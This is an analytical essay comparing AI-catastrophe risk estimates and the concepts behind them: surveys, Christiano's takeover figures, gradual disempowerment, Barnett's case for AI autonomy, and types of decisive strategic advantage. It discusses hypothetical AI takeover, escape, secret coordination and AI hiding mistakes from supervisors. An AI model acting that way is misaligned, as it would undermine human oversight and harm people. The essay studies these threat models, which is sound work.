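*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Most answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last column below comes from the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

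| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. Uncontrollable AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. Governments might also destroy humanity in a war with AI weapons they fully control. The answers to the question about control should therefore have been lower than the answers to the broader question, but they were higher.

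The researchers received their questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap between the two means. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A smaller survey in 2022 also found medians of 5% and 10%. Perhaps researchers found the outcome easier to imagine when the question included a way it might happen.

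Nearly all the researchers also answered a broader question. Assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This is surprisingly low, given that the category is wider than extinction or disempowerment and respondents were assuming very capable AI. They may have been less pessimistic because they also had to put a number on the good outcomes.

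The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already expect doom. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he also objected to the assumption that somebody will build such machines. The broader question explicitly includes that assumption, but the three in the table don't, so it can't explain their higher means. His more general complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem more likely, is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

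All three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance of extinction, or 1% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment. In a separate 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues describe, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction alone by 2100, while superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 0.38%. The gap between 3% and 5% might reflect disempowerment, but the two exercises also had different participants and deadlines.

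### One forecaster, several figures

The concept's effect on probability estimates is easier to see when one person gives a figure for each outcome. Christiano, whose 2019 scenario for AI catastrophe needs no dominant AI, did this in 2023. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, by which he meant a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within those ten years.

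His more detailed figures show how these outcomes overlap:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, but most people survive the first ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano could have answered "What is the risk from AI?" with 20%, 22% or 46% without changing his views. The 20% and 22% estimates are nearly equal, but only about half of each covers the same futures. He also wouldn't blame AI for every death in futures without a takeover, since some might come from a war during a period of rapid technological change.

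He warned that these were rough guesses, and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, so the gap between 20% and 22% is meaningless. But he reached 46% by adding other disasters to the 22% risk of takeover, so that difference is meaningful.

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the real figure is lower because governments may slow development.

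His 22% estimate allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover, while his 50% estimate assumes that development continues at full speed, so the difference doesn't show that he now thinks a takeover is more likely. In 2023 he also guessed that the chance would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. That condition differs from full-speed development, since companies can race each other and still work on safety. The clearest change is in the timing. His earlier estimates mostly concerned the decade after powerful AI arrived, whenever that might be, and he now expects much of the danger by 2029.

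The definition may also have changed slightly. Kind rule by an AI that shared human values would not have counted as a takeover in 2023, but it might fit his description in the lecture.

In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". At a constant 10% a year, the risk over three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is compatible with the coin flip, because he thinks the one-year risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down, and he expects much of the danger to come later. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI, although Constantin (2026) identifies him by his position there in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

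In September, Christiano had used yet another wording, saying he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The word "irreversible" excludes the temporary failures that many policy documents also call loss of control.

CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a figure similar to Christiano's 10%, but the two estimates cover different events and periods. The researcher's is for AI killing all humans, within the next ten years according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Christiano's is for an AI takeover within one year. A takeover in 2027 that everyone survived would fit Christiano's warning but not the researcher's.

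### Recent surveys

Some forecasters define catastrophe by its death toll, which avoids the word "disempowerment." For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

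| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel estimated a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The estimates therefore depended far more on the threshold for harm than on the speed of AI progress.

Deaths are easier to count than influence, but this definition leaves out every future in which people lose power but stay alive. A forecaster who was certain that AI would permanently disempower humanity without killing anyone could answer 0% without contradiction.

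In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders of work on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Most of them had chosen their careers because they worried about such risks, so the figures are a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

The respondents' comments also show that they interpreted the question differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another left out futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many human values. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives even now. Two respondents with identical expectations, including a 5% chance of a deliberate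 handover, could give estimates five percentage points apart if only one of them counted the handover as disempowerment.

Adding a condition can also raise the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using the general question from the 2023 survey with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Someone who expects governments to restrain AI should give a higher answer if told to assume that they won't. But the paper also attributes the gap to an audience that chose to attend, multiple-choice answers and two more years of AI progress, so the comparison doesn't show how much the added word mattered.

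Polls of the public often report the share of people who think an outcome is likely, rather than the probability they assign to it. In an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults described by SmarterArticles, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. If everyone thought that a disaster had a 60% chance of happening, 100% of them might call it likely.

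A survey of national security experts is even harder to convert into a probability. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. An expert who expects a 2% risk and tolerates 1% would be in that majority, but one who expects 15% and tolerates 20% would not.

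Some disagreements are probably too large for a change of definition to resolve. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. By comparison, Christiano's three headline figures differ by a factor of about two.

The choice of concept may explain part of some smaller gaps between estimates. When AI sceptics and people concerned about AI worked together on forecasts, they remained about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both the outcome and the deadline changed, so either could have narrowed the gap.

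### Writing a question that forecasters can answer

A well-posed question has to specify the outcome, whom it affects, how long it must last, the deadline and what forecasters should assume about attempts to prevent it. It should also say what counts as AI causing the outcome and who will judge whether it happened. For example:

*Suppose no government limits the training of AI before 2030. What is the probability that, at the end of 2040, AI systems make the final decisions in governments ruling more than half of the world's people, and that a panel chosen in advance judges that people could not take those decisions back within five years?*

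The five-year test replaces "permanent" because nobody could verify permanence in 2040. The test still requires a judgement about what people could do, so the panel would need evidence, such as the results of a trial in which governments tried to run essential services without AI. The question doesn't require AI systems to have seized power, so it includes gradual disempowerment as well as takeover.

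A question this precise misses some important outcomes. For example, the answer would be "no" if automated companies were making the air unbreathable while human ministers stayed in office. Forecasters therefore need several questions, including separate ones about deaths and about takeovers that people later reverse.

Estimates for different concepts are easier to compare when the same people give them. If Grace and colleagues had asked each researcher about both AI advances in general and uncontrollable AI, anyone who gave the narrower cause a higher probability could have noticed the mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about catastrophes from AI and from any cause, so it could calculate the ratio between the two for each person. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about 67% of the total risk to AI. But some respondents thought AI would soon play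 a part in almost every kind of catastrophe, so even this figure depends on what "caused by AI" means.

Scoring forecasts of the worst outcomes is harder. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to reward the forecasters who gave extinction a high probability, and in every future where somebody can check, those forecasters will look too pessimistic. A good record on smaller events, such as AI disasters that kill at least 50 people, would be some reason to trust a forecaster, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can predict whether humanity will permanently lose power.

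## Whether the wider concepts dilute the idea of catastrophe

A forecaster who counts more futures as catastrophes can report a much higher risk without expecting anything worse to happen. A critic might suspect that the concepts proposed in place of decisive strategic advantage do little more than this, and make AI sound dangerous by giving mild outcomes a frightening name. As an argument, the complaint looks like this:

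1. A concept of catastrophe should pick out outcomes that are extremely bad and that people could still avoid.

2. The wider concepts also cover outcomes that are mild, reversible, welcome or already here.

3. When a frightening term covers such outcomes, people take it less seriously.

4. So the wider concepts weaken the warning about AI.

The first claim is slightly too strong. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would still be a catastrophe, so an outcome can be catastrophic without being avoidable, although it must be avoidable for a warning about it to be useful.

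The third has some experimental support. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 1,819 Americans. Some participants learned about marginal examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and others about severe ones. The researchers concluded, as they had expected, that marginal examples make the harm seem less serious. The studies did not concern AI, and it is reasonable to think a category is milder on average once it includes milder things. But a minister who associates "loss of control" with a false tip on a police website might stop listening before anyone explains the irreversible kind.

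Priorities may also shift without much argument. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that people who care most about the very long-run future now seem more focused on AI risks other than extinction. Hutchinson found little discussion that explained this shift in terms of the very long run. Some possible reasons are good, such as more promising work on alignment, but others are sociological.

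The second claim is true of some concepts and false of others:

| Concept | Can it be mild? | Can people reverse it? | Might they welcome it? | Is it already here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Yes, often | Usually | Rarely | Yes |
| Loss of control (*International AI Safety Report*) | Yes, if the AI does little harm | Only at extreme cost, if at all | Rarely | Not as of February 2026 |
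| Humanity's point of no return for an existential catastrophe | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Prepotent AI | The change is huge, but the harm may be small | No | Possibly | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly | No | Possibly | Some would say so |
| A falling human share of control | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Probably |

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition does dilute the idea of catastrophe. It would be a poor way to count catastrophes, though it may be a good way to collect data on failures. Humanity's point of no return doesn't dilute the idea, because it can't be mild if the outcome in question is an existential catastrophe. Nor does the share of control, which is a measurement and can fall by two percentage points without a catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment and prepotent AI are the difficult cases, because they might leave people well off.

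### Whether humanity was ever in control

People can't lose control of their future if they never had it. *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a forum post, points out that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and widespread disease would follow. The post argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as groups compete. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that the potential for loss of control, as it defines the term, has existed for a long time.

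This objection partly applies even to modern democracies. Most voters might want a company to shut down a data centre and still not get their way, because property law protects the company. But a large and determined majority could usually get the law changed, so people still have collective control, though it is slow and partial.

According to the post, there is still plenty to worry about, and the worries can be stated more clearly. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future through strong coordination. The post's example of the first is the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulation. Those people may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but far less over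 their own lives.

One commenter replies that AI could take away humanity's *potential* to control its future, even if humanity has never used that potential. Similarly, a teenager who has never chosen a career still loses something by going to prison for life. Another commenter suggests that the arrival of AI may be humanity's first and last chance to take control. As the commenter admits, this is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one such chance among several, but it would matter much more if true.

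The economist Robin Hanson similarly objects that it seems arbitrary to fear AI descendants more than human ones, because people's values have changed enormously over the centuries and would keep changing without AI. Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that if human values would drift even without AI until the future was worthless by our standards, that is a reason to want more control over the future, but it doesn't make a worthless future created by AI any better.

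Carlsmith thinks our being glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values is a bad test of whether values changed for the better, because almost everyone is glad that the process which created them didn't produce someone with different values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of our values after thinking them through. If Aristotle would have come to agree that slavery is wrong, then stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reflection explains much of the change. If he is right, the Greeks might have had good reason to be horrified by our values, and history isn't reassuring enough to support the objection.

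The "never in control" objection therefore shows that a lack of control isn't catastrophic in itself. The post separates whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. According to the post, AI could be much worse by our standards than farming was by those of hunter-gatherers.

### The return of a threshold

The obvious way to keep past changes from counting as catastrophes is to call a loss of control catastrophic only if it is both severe and permanent. The rise of farming would then not count, because although it did great harm, later generations could still abolish slavery and learn to treat disease. A critic may answer that these conditions bring back the sort of sharp line the wider concepts were supposed to avoid.

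The wider concepts do partly dilute the idea of catastrophe, but the standard definition is imprecise too. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a standard definition of existential catastrophe as either extinction or the "permanent and drastic" destruction of humanity's potential, which leaves open how much loss counts as drastic. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. Forethought argues that futures probably do vary continuously, since different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them in very different ways.

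A sharp line can lead to bad decisions. In Forethought's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Forethought divides an action's effect into two parts:

effect = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x means that people take the action, and b means the baseline, in which they waste the opportunity. If the future is worth 100 without the world government and 95 with it, the effect is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Someone who counted only existential catastrophes would see the gain of 1, miss the loss of 5, and support the government.

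The same thing can happen with disempowerment. Suppose a catastrophe means losing more than half of the future's possible value. A policy that raises the share of that value people keep from 45% to 55% then prevents a catastrophe, while one that raises it from 55% to 95% doesn't, although it does four times as much good.

Requiring a catastrophe to be severe and permanent therefore does bring back a threshold, but it is based on how much is lost for good rather than on whether one party is strong enough to dominate. Rival AI systems could cause that much lasting loss without any of them gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The threshold does little harm if people use it to decide what to call a catastrophe but compare policies by their whole effect.

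### A decline that people might welcome

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argues that humanity could lose most of its power without a catastrophe. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth, status and decision-making falls but they live alongside and cooperate with AI systems. He challenged Kulveit and colleagues on the same point in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025.

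His main example is the landowning aristocracy, which dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position over the next century or two. Many individual aristocrats still did well, some by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. People could similarly become richer while their share of the world's power shrank.

Barnett also thinks such a change may be fair to the AI systems. People let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no good reason to deny this to an equally sophisticated mind because it runs on silicon. Suppose parents had a child genetically engineered to serve them. The law would protect the child from abuse, but if the child developed wishes of its own, even a harmless wish to collect paperclips, the parents could have its mind rewritten. Most people would be horrified. He thinks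 much of the discussion of AI alignment takes a similar attitude to AI systems that could have rich mental lives.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) proposes that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. He accepts that people know much less about how AI systems will behave than about how children grow up, so he favours extending these freedoms gradually and restricting systems that do harm.

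Barnett's definition of "peaceful" excludes AI systems that leave people very poor, heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive, or subvert the law so that people lose all their rights. Critch's automated companies, which destroy the air and water people need, are therefore not a counterexample to his argument. Barnett and the people who warn of gradual disempowerment could agree that those futures would be terrible, and disagree mainly about how likely a decline is to stay peaceful.

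The aristocrats' decline may be a poor guide to what would happen with AI. One reader observed that their share of wealth fell because other people earned wages, whereas AI wages would probably stay close to the cost of running the AIs, as Davidson also argues. This casts doubt on whether a peaceful decline would happen by itself, but it doesn't show that one would be bad.

A more serious reply is that lawful behaviour may not protect people. In the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt imagines AI systems that gain power without violence and then decide that people use too many resources. They use legitimate means to reduce people's rights and then their numbers, until a small population is left in something like a nature reserve. Barnett concedes in the same discussion that a lawful future could be almost worthless, for instance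 if AI systems built a civilisation across the galaxies in which nobody was conscious, though he thinks conscious AI with rich experiences is more likely.

Cotton-Barratt's example shows how people without power depend on the goodwill of those who have it. Barnett answers that individuals already depend on others in this way. The rest of humanity is vastly stronger than any one person and doesn't fully share that person's values, but it hasn't violently disempowered that person, because war is costly and risky and trade usually works better.

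This is a good answer if AI systems have the same reasons to protect people that people have to protect each other, but they may not. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described liberal democracy to Robert Wiblin in an interview as an "aberration" in history. In his view, countries became democratic because they could keep up with their rivals only if their people were educated and free, and AI could end that dependence. States do look after many people who can't work, such as the very old, but the voters who pay for this have old parents and expect to be old one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. Carlsmith likewise thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws would still protect people if AI systems held most of the hard power.

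Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, pointed out that Neanderthals died out largely because of human activity, even though early humans also had reasons to avoid violence and often fought each other. Barnett replied that this shows only that a less capable population sometimes dies out, not that it will do so by default. He is right, but showing that it sometimes happens is enough to justify a warning.

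Cotton-Barratt agrees that some AI systems should be free to gain wealth lawfully, but thinks that people are responsible for which systems they create. If an oracle said that the babies in a particular nursery would grow up to be extremely influential, it would be right to take unusual care over their upbringing, and doing so would not deny them any rights.

Barnett's argument succeeds against anyone who treats permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe by definition. It doesn't apply in the same way to Carlsmith's 2021 argument, where the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is a separate premise that readers can reject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He holds that a future humans don't control needn't be a disaster, but that making it a good one seems very hard, especially if people lose control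 without meaning to.

Permanence matters even for someone who finds Barnett persuasive, because people could not correct a mistaken decision to hand over power permanently. If they could take power back after twenty years, they could try a handover and learn whether the AI systems kept to the agreement.

### False alarms and late alarms

Broad terms may also lead people to report minor failures as disasters. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, a newspaper could truthfully report 10,000 losses of control in a year when nothing terrible happened, and it might run much the same headline the next year if an AI escaped permanently.

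A narrow definition may apply only when it is too late to act. Suppose a broad definition catches 90% of the failures that would otherwise lead to disaster, but produces so many trivial reports that officials properly investigate only one in ten. If early investigation always works, they prevent 9% of the disasters. Now suppose a narrow definition catches 40% of these failures. Officials investigate them all but are too late to prevent disaster in three-quarters of cases, so they prevent 10% of the disasters.

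With these invented figures, the two definitions perform almost equally well. But officials can improve the broad one by sorting reports by severity. If sorting lets them investigate half of the dangerous failures that the broad definition catches, they prevent 45% of the disasters. Sorting doesn't help the narrow definition, because its main problem is that reports arrive late.

This works only if officials can tell from an early report that a failure is dangerous, and sometimes they can't. If an AI hides a small mistake from its supervisor, that might be a harmless quirk or the first sign of something much worse. The broad definition is still the better starting point, because officials can't sort failures that a narrower definition would leave unreported.

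Small failures can be reported without being called catastrophes. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses without counting them as crashes, and Stix and colleagues' word "deviation" could similarly be used for small AI failures. The false-alarm problem is therefore a good reason to use different words for small and permanent failures, but it gives little reason to stop counting the small ones.

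### What an outcome doesn't explain

Even if everyone agreed on how severe, permanent and bad the outcomes would be, the wider concepts would still describe only how things end. Unlike decisive strategic advantage, they don't explain why an AI would win or when a hostile one would act.

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* uses the concept to find the moment when safety starts to depend on what AI systems want. From that moment, the systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried, so people are relying on them not to try, and may not know it. A fall in people's share of control from 60% to 50% doesn't mark any such change.

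A writer who drops the assumption of overwhelming strength also has to explain why an AI would attack when it might lose. In his 2024 framework, Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on AI systems being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI that might lose has to weigh the chance of failure against what it could gain by behaving well. This makes the case for expecting an attack less certain, as Barnett's point about the cost of war suggests.

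A term for an outcome doesn't have to explain its cause. The word "famine" applies whether the cause is drought, war or a blockade, and relief workers would find it harder to count the hungry if they used a separate word for each. They still need to know the cause to prevent the next famine. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation of gradual disempowerment may be wrong, but it gives a cause that doesn't require any AI to win a fight.

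A defender of the older concept could instead widen it. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* describes four versions:

| Type of decisive strategic advantage | What would disempower humanity |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over |
| Coordination | Several AI systems are able to work together to take over, and do so |
| Short-term correlation | Many AI systems seek power at around the same time, without coordinating |
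| Long-term correlation | Many AI systems seek power over a long period, without coordinating |

These versions call for different precautions. Stopping AI systems from communicating secretly could prevent coordination, but it wouldn't help if a war gave them all a reason to seek power in the same week. If one AI system escaped in January and another in July, people would have six months to deal with the first, but they might have to deal with both at once if the escapes were three days apart.

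The widened concept has its own dilution problem, because it can cover groups that nobody fears. If all the world's farmers stopped work for a year, most other people would starve, so farmers arguably have something like a correlation advantage over everyone else. Nobody worries about this, because farmers have little reason to stop and need other people too. The author asks a similar question about human groups in general, namely how much our safety from them depends on their motives and how much on other things. A unilateral advantage is alarming by itself, but an argument based on the correlation versions has to rest mostly on evidence that many AI systems would seek power at once.

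It is therefore more useful to keep the terms separate and assess each one. Suppose a country runs its power grid, banks and tax office on AI from five companies. Its security service finds that no single system could seize control and that the systems have no way to coordinate. This reduces concern about the first two kinds of decisive strategic advantage. A separate exercise shows that officials couldn't run any of these services without AI, and that training enough people to do so would take eight years. The government would waste money by spending more on keeping the five systems apart, and should start training people instead.
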